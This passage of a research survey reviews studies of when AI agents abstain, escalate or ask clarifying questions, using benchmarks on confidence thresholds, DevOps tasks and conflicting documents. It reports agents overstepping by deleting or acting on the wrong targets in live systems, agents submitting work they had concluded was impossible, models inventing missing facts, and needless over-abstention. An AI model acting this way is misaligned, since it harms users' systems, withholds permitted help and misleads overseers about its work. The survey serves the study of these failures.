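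The combination worked much better for both models, probably because it turned the decision into a short calculation. If predictions are right 91% of the time and a wrong one counts as four reviews, acting on a prediction has an expected loss of 0.09 × 4 = 0.36 reviews, which is less than one review. A model needs to know the penalty for an error to set up this calculation, and it needs some room to work it out. GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly about one time in eight when the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

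These results are less certain than their reported precision implies. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 for the others. The results cover only two models, and GPT-5-mini has no film-ratings results because of a content filter, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Every prediction was a choice between two options, which is simpler than most of what an agent does.

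The experiment was also easier for the models than a real job would be. Nobody tells the refund agent how often it is right or asks it after each decision whether to escalate. The experiment therefore tests whether a model weighs a doubt sensibly once someone has raised it, not whether it would notice the doubt by itself or remember a rule from the start of a long conversation.

### Giving the model a confidence target

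In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues left open whether existing models would follow a stated confidence threshold. In their 2026 paper, they tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The prompt stated how much credit a model would get for abstaining. With 75% credit, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

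All four models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose, so the instruction changed their decisions. When abstaining earned 50%, the equivalent of losing a point for each wrong answer, telling the models about the rule improved all four scores. On a scale where 1 means every answer is right and 0 is the score for declining every question, Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46. But at 75% and 90%, all four still answered far too often and would have scored higher by declining every question.

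These were leading models in late 2025. None of the experiments in this section included GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026, which may follow a target better. The most recent test, in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026), used Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four much smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made these models abstain *less*, by 5.5 percentage points on average.

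Some of the models' decisions were inconsistent across thresholds. If a model declines a question when told to answer only if it is at least 50% sure, it should also decline when told it must be 90% sure. One version of OLMo 3 broke this pattern on 40% of the questions, declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one. This might be partly random noise, or the number in the prompt might change how confident the model is, but either way a developer couldn't use the number to control when the model declines.

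Moon then added a line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." With the threshold at 75%, average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. Changing the threshold still made almost no difference, with abstention at 93% for a threshold of 50% and 92% for a threshold of 90%. Four other models, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, abstained less and so could have become much more cautious, but the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

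The rule's wording affected abstention far more than its threshold did. With the threshold kept at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 10% and 35%. A line that permitted the model to abstain without stating a threshold produced a rate of 55%.

Larger models can be just as sensitive to wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to answer only if their confidence was above a certain level, and otherwise to choose an option that meant asking a better-informed model for advice. The prompt used for GPT-4o barely worked on Gemma 3 27B, which almost never asked for advice until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of these made Gemma ask more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%. A developer who had tried only one wording might have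 drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

GPT-4o did respond to the confidence level the prompt required, but according to Moon, it declined 47% of the questions even when that level was only 10%. Each multiple-choice question had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time and the model should have answered all of them.

Moon also checked whether the small models could apply a threshold if they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But in the earlier test, where they had to estimate their own confidence, raising the threshold hardly changed what either model did. This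 difference is a reason for caution about DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results, since their prompts also gave the model an accuracy figure.

Suppose a shop tells its refund agent to escalate "if you are less than 90% confident", and the agent starts sending more cases to the supervisor. The shop can't tell whether the agent is applying the 90% threshold or just reacting to the mention of escalation. It could find out by running the same cases with 50% and 99% in the prompt. If the number of escalations stays the same, the agent isn't using the figure.

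### Permission to say "I don't know"

A simpler instruction lets the model decline to answer and leaves the threshold to its judgement. In another part of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o first had to answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers then added an option to decline and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. They also told the model, "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o then answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and declined the other 56.6%.

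So the instruction prevented 22.9 wrong answers and 33.7 right ones per hundred questions. The next table compares these figures with two other cases. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures follow from Kalai and colleagues' published scores, and compare its behaviour with no instruction about abstaining to its behaviour when told always to guess. The OLMo 3 figures come from Moon's test with the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%.

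| Model | Declined, per 100 questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to play safe | 57 | 34 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no instruction | 33 | 9 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 7B, "I abstain" line | 97 | 31 | 66 |

Claude Opus 4.5 avoided about as many errors as GPT-4o while giving up roughly a quarter as many right answers, although the two models were given different versions of the questions. OLMo 3 declined nearly everything, which prevented many errors only because most of its answers would have been wrong.

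If the model escalates a case it would have gotten right, instead of abstaining, a person supplies the answer and the shop pays for an unnecessary review. Suppose the GPT-4o figures were for refund decisions, a mistake cost four times as much as a review, and the supervisor were always right. For every hundred cases, having GPT-4o decide them all would cost as much as 145 reviews. Letting it choose which cases to escalate would cost 57 reviews plus 13.4 mistakes at four reviews each, or about 110 reviews. Sending every case to the supervisor would cost 100. The instruction would therefore save money compared with no escalation, but escalating every case would save more. Letting GPT-4o choose is the cheapest option only if a mistake costs between about 2.5 and 3.2 reviews.

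GPT-4o wasn't very good at choosing which questions to decline. It got 69% of the questions it still answered right, only slightly better than the 64% it got when answering everything. Its choices weren't random, since it was more likely to decline when its token probabilities showed low confidence, but it also declined many questions that it would have got right.

Other models respond very differently to such permission. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions with the same prompt, but Moon reports that in *I-CALM* an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B stop answering most questions. According to Moon, *I-CALM* also found that models respond much more strongly to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for mistakes. That would fit the results with the "I abstain" line, where abstention depended on how the prompt presented the option and hardly at all on the stakes.

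### Unanswerable questions and the effect of reasoning

So far the questions all had answers, and the model only had to decide whether it knew them. Escalation instructions also have to cover cases where nobody could answer from the information given. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 questions of this kind, mixed with ordinary ones, and tested 20 models. The questions fall into six groups:

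- questions with no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics
- questions based on a false premise
- questions about events too recent for the model to know about
- questions that depend on personal opinion
- questions with missing facts, such as what dose a dog needs at 5 mg per kilogram when nobody has given its weight
- questions where it isn't clear what the user means

A model passed if it said it didn't know, asked for the missing information, or pointed out the problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, marked the responses and agreed with human markers 88% of the time.

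The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, followed by GPT-4o at 69% and OpenAI's o1 at 66%. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. These models are out of date, but the test still shows which problems are hard to spot. Models did well on questions with no known answer and badly when a fact was missing. The refund agent has the second problem when a seasonal notice doesn't say which dates count.

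Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a longer system prompt that tells the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing when there isn't enough evidence, and to ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a mistake. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often on unanswerable questions, without much increase in needless abstention. This supports describing the situations in which a model should stop, as well as telling it to stop when unsure. But the researchers doubt that the prompt makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty. Its descriptions also match the types of question in the test quite closely, so it might help less with problems that its author didn't foresee.

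Training models to reason had the opposite effect. DeepSeek R1 Distill is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training in reasoning, and s1.1 is a similar version of Qwen2.5 32B.

| Reasoning model | Abstention on unanswerable questions, before and after reasoning training | Accuracy on other questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

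Both models answered questions more accurately but became much worse at declining to answer when they should. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing a missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can to some extent distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones internally, but their answers don't reflect this. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training caused the drop in abstention, because it rewards correct final answers to problems that always have one.

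DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did find that reasoning helped, but reasoning alone did not improve Qwen3.5-9B's choices and made it escalate less, which is the same tendency that Kirichenko and colleagues found. Reasoning helped that model only when the prompt also gave the cost of a mistake. The prompt already supplied the accuracy figure and required an explicit choice between acting and escalating, so the model then had a definite calculation to do. A model that gets the question about the dog has to notice for itself that something is missing, and it can use the extra reasoning to invent a plausible weight.

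GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, since more reasoning improved its choices by 8.5 points even without the cost. Also, one study changes a setting on a single model, while the other compares models before and after training. Kirichenko and colleagues could change the setting alone on o1, and the results were mixed. On science questions with missing information, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

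These results suggest that developers who add a reasoning guardrail should specify what the model should reason about. "Think carefully before you act" may just produce a better argument for acting. "List the facts the policy requires and say which are missing, then compare the cost of a wrong refund with the cost of a review" gives the model something to check. Moon cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues with a similar result: frontier models made better decisions about whether to answer when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

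### Explicit rules for transferring customers

Customer-service agents are often told explicitly when to hand over to a person, as in OpenAI's retail example. The best-known test of such agents is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent with a company's rulebook and access to its database serves a customer played by another model. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the benchmark as having 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with rules such as limits on cancelling orders and a requirement to confirm returns.

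GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks. Yao and colleagues also measured how often an agent succeeded at the same task eight times in a row, which was less than 25% of the time in the retail tasks. So the models of 2024 couldn't be relied on to follow a rule every time, even when anyone could check afterwards whether they had.

These scores cover every kind of mistake, however, and the scoring method makes failures to escalate hard to detect. The test compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. Suppose a customer asks for something the agent isn't allowed to do and should be transferred to a person. Transferring the customer and simply refusing both leave the orders unchanged, so the test can't distinguish them. But if the agent transfers a customer whose order it should have changed, the database is wrong and the agent fails. A high score is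 therefore better evidence that an agent avoids needless transfers than that it makes necessary ones.

A successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom support, where the customer also has tools, as in a real call about a broken phone connection. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in the original test's tasks and scoring, so small differences between models' scores on it may not be meaningful.

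A fair comparison of the two kinds of trigger would run the same agent on the same customers twice, once with "transfer if you are unsure" and once with a list of conditions, and count missed and needless transfers separately. The overall success rates in τ-bench can't provide this comparison. The closest evidence is indirect. In the household simulation in the last section, the number of steps taken predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence, which favours explicit conditions. But Moon's small models could hardly compare a stated probability with a stated threshold when shown their own answer, so even a condition that only requires comparing two numbers has to be tested on the model that will use it.

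## Do agents ask when a task is incomplete or contradicts itself?

The experiments in the last section mostly asked the model directly whether to act, or offered "I don't know" as an answer. An agent working on a task has to notice for itself that something is missing, often halfway through. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this by creating gaps in tasks that leading models could otherwise do.

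They used 300 tasks. Half involved changing the code of large software projects, and half involved writing database queries in the language SQL. Annotators removed or obscured several pieces of information in each task, which made 1,131 gaps in all:

- 42% were missing information. One query had to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defined "quick".
- 36% were ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which different people would list differently.
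- 22% were contradictions. In one task, a requirement gave administrators a special privilege and another source said otherwise.

Reviewers rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a sensible guess, such as retrying a failed request three times. The details needed to fill the remaining gaps were only in a file the agent couldn't read, so it had to ask for them.

Most of the gaps became apparent only after the work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the SQL tasks when Trinh and colleagues gave it access to the database and its documentation, but only 11% without that access. An agent told to ask any questions before starting would therefore have missed most of them. That instruction would have worked best for contradictions, because the conflicting statements were often in the task description itself.

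### Scoring the questions

The agent asks by calling a tool named ask_human. The tool uses another model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare the question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues call the skill they are testing "selective escalation", but the agent is asking clarifying questions, since it takes the answer and continues the task itself.

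An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Recall ($R$) is the share of the gaps that the agent's questions resolved, and precision ($P$) is the share of its questions that targeted a gap:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of these is 44%, but Ask-F1 is only 14.5% because it is the harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower figure. An agent that asks only one question, and resolves one gap with it, has 100% precision and 20% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

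Ask-F1 doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. An agent that can delete a customer's data should be more willing to risk needless questions than one that drafts emails, but the score penalises needless questions equally for both agents. The simulated person is also stricter than a colleague would be. It fills only one gap when a question covers two, and it doesn't answer very broad questions.

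### What happened when agents had to ask

In the table below, a model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts. "Full information" means the researchers supplied all the missing answers at the start.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQL** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
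| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

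The asking tool helped. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that models passed no more than 5% of the time without it, and with it Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39.3% of the SQL tasks. That is still less than half its pass rate with full information. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per SQL task, although the tasks had about four gaps each.

The pass rates understate how well the models notice gaps, because a model fails a task if it misses even one. Recall is a fairer measure of that ability, but someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised will care more about the pass rate.

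Newer models improved unevenly. Across both kinds of task, GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the gaps, about twice GPT-5.4's 25%, and passed 29% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 50%, up from its predecessor's 49%. Developers have since released stronger models.

Trinh and colleagues varied whether the agent could ask and whether it needed to, but not how firmly the prompt told it to ask. Their results therefore show how models use an opportunity to ask, and a stronger instruction might have raised the scores. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with rewards for asking relevant questions did raise its scores.

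### Noticing a problem and submitting anyway

Trinh and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 sort more than 3,600 failed runs by what went wrong, and they checked samples of its work by hand. The GPT models usually failed without detecting any gap. When asked to find mentorship badges in a database, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another task, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the column didn't exist according to the documentation.

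Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to notice the problem. In some SQL tasks it wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. When it had no tool for asking questions, it recognised that it was stuck but submitted anyway in 45% of the runs where it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, though there were only 20 such runs. With the tool, the figure was still 40% (8 of 20 runs), and these runs are harder to excuse because the agent could have asked.

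An escalation instruction would have to address a different step for each of these two models. "If unsure, ask" does little when a model isn't uncertain, so GPT-5.4 might do better with an instruction to check that each term in the request matches something in the documentation. Claude Opus 4.6 might need a rule for acting on the uncertainty it already has, such as "if you conclude that the task can't be done as written, ask instead of submitting". Nobody tested either instruction here.

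Gemini 3.1 Pro changed most when it could ask a person. Without that option, 56% of its tool-use failures on SQL tasks came from never making the critical tool call, and 38% came from making a call with the wrong details. With it, wrong details accounted for 82%. Trinh and colleagues conclude that access to a person prompted Gemini to act, but mostly incorrectly. But the number of classified tool-use failures fell from 50 to 17, and those with wrong details fell from 19 to 14.

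### Vague instructions and the wrong target

An agent that maintains live systems can do lasting damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on DevOps work, which involves releasing software and keeping it running. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old branches of a project, restarting a service or rolling back a release. Each task comes in 32 wordings, making 2,208 prompts.

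The wordings differ in three ways. The intended action can be explicit or vague, the target can be identified by a unique name or by a phrase like "the old one", and the operation can be described as taking place in a contained environment or on a shared live system, where a mistake would spread. Everything else stays the same, including the correct action. A run is a safe success if the agent performs that action on the right object and does nothing more. The agent oversteps if it touches the wrong object or does more than the task requires, for example by deleting a whole folder to remove one file.

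The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted, pooled across five combinations of model and harness. Each pair of figures compares the clearest wording with the vaguest, except in the last row, which compares a contained operation with a far-reaching one.

| What changed in the instruction | Safe success | Acted on a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% |
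| Target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% |
| Scale of possible damage | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% |

When the target was unclear, the agents usually picked a plausible one and acted on it. Some became more cautious as the instruction got vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, acted in 65.3% of runs when the instruction named the target fully and 36.4% when it was vaguest. DeepSeek-v4 hardly changed, acting in 82.9% and 81.3% of runs respectively.

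Agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. They overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, although the paper's abstract gives the higher range as the share of all runs. Models rank differently on the two measures. DeepSeek-v4 had one of the lowest rates of overstepping when it acted, but the highest rate across all runs because it acted so often.

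Ji and colleagues switched off confirmation, so no person saw a command before it ran. The results measure whether the agents held back on their own, and an organization that approved each command would see fewer accidents. The study also didn't vary any instruction to ask. It shows what agents do when an instruction is vague and they must decide for themselves whether to stop.

### Why danger doesn't prompt a question

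The agents asked more often as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues explain that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask. If an agent has to delete "the failed checkpoint" (a saved copy of a model) and finds three, it can list them and ask which one the user means. An instruction can be dangerous without missing any information the agent could ask for. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 42.0% of runs when the possible damage was smaller and 47.1% when it was greater, a result that Ji and colleagues describe as flat.

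Vague intent had a less regular effect. As the intended action became less clear, the same agent's asking rate rose from 30.2% to 33.9% and then 63.1%, but fell to 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that when a request is extremely vague, the agent can't say what is missing, so it guesses or stops without asking. Their explanation fits the numbers, but they didn't test it separately.

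The agents in UnderSpecBench responded to signs that they might be wrong, but much less to signs that an error would do serious damage. This is a mistake, because an agent should need more confidence to act without asking when an error would do more damage.

Only the wording of the instruction changed, though. An agent that inspected its surroundings would have found the same files whether or not the instruction described a live system, and might reasonably have discounted the warning. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect "this is production" to work as an escalation instruction. It would be safer to name the action and say what to do, as in "before deleting anything in production, list what you will delete and wait for a reply".

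### The same model in different harnesses

Ji and colleagues ran one model, which they call Codex-5.1-mini, in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. The model asked questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

| Outcome, share of all runs | OpenCode | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Asked a question | 10.5% | 31.8% |
| Stopped with a plan, analysis or dry run | 25.7% | 18.6% |
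| Safe success | 25.3% | 15.5% |
| Overstepped | 32.2% | 32.6% |

They conjecture that Codex makes asking more prominent by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. They didn't test this by adding or removing such a tool, and the two harnesses differ in other ways, including their instructions to the model.

Overstepping was as common in Codex as in OpenCode, so the extra questions didn't prevent any. The model asked them in runs where it would otherwise have succeeded or stopped harmlessly. Some may still have been worthwhile, since a safe success after a vague instruction can be a lucky guess. But a developer who counted only the questions would conclude that Codex had made the agent safer, and the table contains no evidence of that.

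Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs. Ji and colleagues therefore regard asking as mainly a property of the model. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) found more variation between harnesses. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses. When the task was incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses, which included Codex. Most of that spread comes from NullClaw, and much of the spread in UnderSpecBench comes from one unusual model, so neither study settles whether the model or the harness matters more. An escalation instruction needs testing in the harness that will run it.

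### Rules that nobody mentioned

AM-Bench also compares different kinds of gap. Each of its 48 tasks has one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. When the goal was missing, agents completed 13.8% of the tasks, compared with 77.0% for the complete versions. When a restriction was missing, they completed 77.5%, and all of those runs broke the omitted restriction.

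Marking an agent down for breaking a rule it never saw may seem unfair, but it tests what happens when a developer forgets to write a rule down. If the prompt for a shop's refund agent leaves out the $500 limit, the agent can pay an $800 refund without any reason for doubt. Huang and colleagues note that agents rarely ask when restrictions are unclear. Their figures imply that agents asked in at most about a tenth of the runs where a restriction was missing.

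Nobody answered the agents' questions in this study. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. The share of runs that finished the task without breaking a restriction rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal was missing, and from zero to 3.2% when a restriction was missing. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the answer to one question supplies everything the agent needs. Even so, asking would have helped little with missing restrictions, and the remedy is to state them in the task. The study compared tasks, models and harnesses, but not different instructions to ask.

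### Having a way to ask

Several other studies gave agents a way to ask questions and counted how often they used it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each attempted 100 sessions of office tasks with details missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the first two models asked, their first question came on average 43% of the way through for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That could be too late if the agent has already sent an email or made a payment.

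*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) altered the descriptions of tasks in simulated environments so that a requirement was missing or wrong. An agent that asked about the requirement received the full original description. Across five models, agents asked no questions in 82.2% of 2,250 runs. In ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 altered tasks that it had completed with the full description, and it never asked in 59 of them. The researchers also ran the altered tasks with questions blocked, so they varied whether agents could ask, rather than whether they were instructed to.

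*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* took its tasks from *LHAW* (2026), whose own experiments did include an instruction to ask. The *LHAW* system prompt warned agents that an automatic grader would check their output and told them, "Use the ask_user tool to ask the user for any missing details." Agents still had to decide whether any details were missing. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) compared neutral, moderate and strong encouragement to ask, and found that models didn't interact with the user unless the prompt explicitly told them to. That result is from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models.

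### Telling a coding agent to check for gaps

More recently, Edwards and Schuster (2026) compared prompts in *Ask or Assume?*. They removed details from tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and gave the incomplete tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.5 under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The agent couldn't ask | 54.8% |
| The prompt told the agent at each turn to check for missing details and ask | 61.2% |
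| A separate agent watched for missing details | 69.4% |
| The prompt stated that details were missing and required a question first | 70.4% |

The first and second arrangements differed in both the instruction and the chance to ask, so the 6.4-point gain can't be attributed to the wording alone. The second and last arrangements both let the agent ask but gave it different instructions. The agent's solve rate was 9 points higher when it was required to ask a question, but the prompt also revealed that something was missing, which a real developer wouldn't know in advance.

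The 70.4% is less certain than the other figures. An online summary of *Ask or Assume?* gives it as the score with compulsory questions, but *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised paper, gives it as the score with a complete description. The 54.8% may be too high. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems, and a model that has memorised a problem can fill in a missing detail without asking.

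The separate agent follows the work and looks for missing information while the main agent edits the code. According to the blog post, this arrangement asked questions on 68.8% of tasks, about three per task. It solved 76.9% of the tasks where it asked nothing, nearly the same as the 77.6% solved by the agent that had no way to ask. Not asking therefore barely lowered its success rate on those tasks, which is good evidence that it chose well when not to ask.

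The separate agent also asked earlier, with most of its questions coming in the early and middle stages of the task. When a single agent had to check for gaps while doing the work, 43.9% of its questions came late, after it had probably committed to an approach. A plausible reason for the difference is that the separate agent had no code of its own to finish.

With Kimi K2.6, the separate agent solved 69.4% of the tasks, the same share as with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it asked questions on 87% of the tasks, with an average of 8.7 questions per task, so a person would have had far more to answer.

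It isn't clear how well Edwards and Schuster's method works elsewhere. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, tested coding agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a limit of five questions. It reports that agents using either Edwards and Schuster's method or a plain prompt often failed to ask necessary questions, because both approaches rely on the model to decide whether to ask. The rival method scored higher with all four models.

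## What do models do when the documents they read disagree?

In many AI systems, software searches the web or a collection of documents for passages related to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its context. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The documents a model reads can disagree with each other or with what the model learned in training. For example, a shop's refund agent might find one page that gives customers 30 days to request a refund and another that gives them 60. Or it might find only one page, which allows 14 days, after learning from thousands of other shops' websites that 30 is normal. A rule to escalate "if two policy documents disagree" covers only the first case. In the second, the agent should follow the shop's page.

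Models don't always do that, because some rely too much on their training and others on whatever the search returns. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, tried to detect such clashes using Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Prompting achieved 71.2% on F1, which combines precision and recall like the Ask-F1 score in the last section. F1 was 84.3% with small trained components that separately assessed whether two texts had the same subject and whether they agreed on the facts. Developers who rent a model over the internet usually can't add such components, because they don't have access to its internals. They can instead ask the model the question twice, with and without the documents, and compare the answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, found that this check was right 81% of the time on 100 examples.

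### Why the type of conflict matters

The right response to conflicting documents depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research study, sorts search results into five types and prescribes a response for each, based on how a person would typically answer.

| Type | Example | Prescribed response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Two sites say the Titanic sailed on "10 April 1912" and in "April 1912" | Answer directly, without hedging |
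| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Sources disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | Sites of different ages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the newest figure, and mention older ones if useful |
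| Misinformation | One site has the wrong release date for a television series | Ignore the wrong source |

No single approach works for all five. A model that always reports both sides will present an out-of-date page as a legitimate view, and one that always picks the newest source will hide a real scientific dispute.

None of the prescribed responses is to hand the question to a person. Cattan and colleagues preferred a combined answer, though they mention that other researchers have models ask the user to clarify underspecified questions. A combined answer makes sense for a search engine, because a neutral summary fully answers a question about fasting. But a refund agent that neutrally summarises two policies still has to decide whether to pay the customer. If neither document is outdated or wrong, someone with authority over the policy has to choose between them.

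### The CONFLICTS benchmark

Cattan and colleagues built CONFLICTS, a benchmark of 458 questions with an average of 9.2 search results each. Two annotators labelled every question independently and settled their disagreements, and a third reviewed the labels. The labels were no conflict for 161 questions, complementary information for 115, conflicting opinions for 115, outdated information for 62 and misinformation for 5.

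The researchers compared four prompts:

- Plain: the model gets the question and the search results.
- Pipeline: the model first names the type of conflict, then gets a second request to write an answer with that type in mind.
- Taxonomy-aware: the model gets the definitions of the five types, and names the type and answers in a single response.
- Oracle: the prompt tells the model the correct type.

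The table shows how often each model's response followed the prescribed behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the responses, and its judgements matched human ones 89% of the time on a sample of 100.

| Model | Plain | Pipeline | Taxonomy-aware | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.4% | 71.6% | 76.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.2% | 67.5% | 68.3% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.2% | 74.9% | 70.0% | 88.6% |
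| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.0% | 75.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.7% | 75.1% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 68.3% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 89.3% |

Naming the type of conflict before answering improved the responses by 9 points on average. Naming it and answering in one step improved them by 6.8 points according to these figures, although the paper's text gives 5.5. The oracle prompt, which told the models the type of conflict, added 24 points, so they could mostly write a suitable answer once they knew the type. Identifying it themselves was harder, and when asked only to name the type, they were right between 53.1% and 65.3% of the time.

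Turning on thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score with the plain prompt by only 2.6 points, while using the pipeline without thinking raised it by 9.4. This is further evidence that a reasoning guardrail should tell the model what to reason about.

The gain varied widely by type of conflict, however. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, the pipeline raised the score on conflicting opinions from 36.2% to 73.3%. On outdated information and misinformation combined, the score rose from 74.2% to 75.8%, or one more question out of 67. The score on complementary information didn't change, and the score on questions with no conflict fell slightly. So nearly all of the gain came from getting the model to report both sides of a debate. The extra reasoning barely helped with outdated information, such as an old refund policy beside a new one.

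The models found the right facts more often than they handled them properly. For questions with one correct answer, between 86% and 94% of responses contained it, whichever prompt the researchers used. But a response could pass this check even if it also gave a wrong answer. For example, "30 days, though some pages say 45" would pass if either number was right.

### Telling models to acknowledge disagreement

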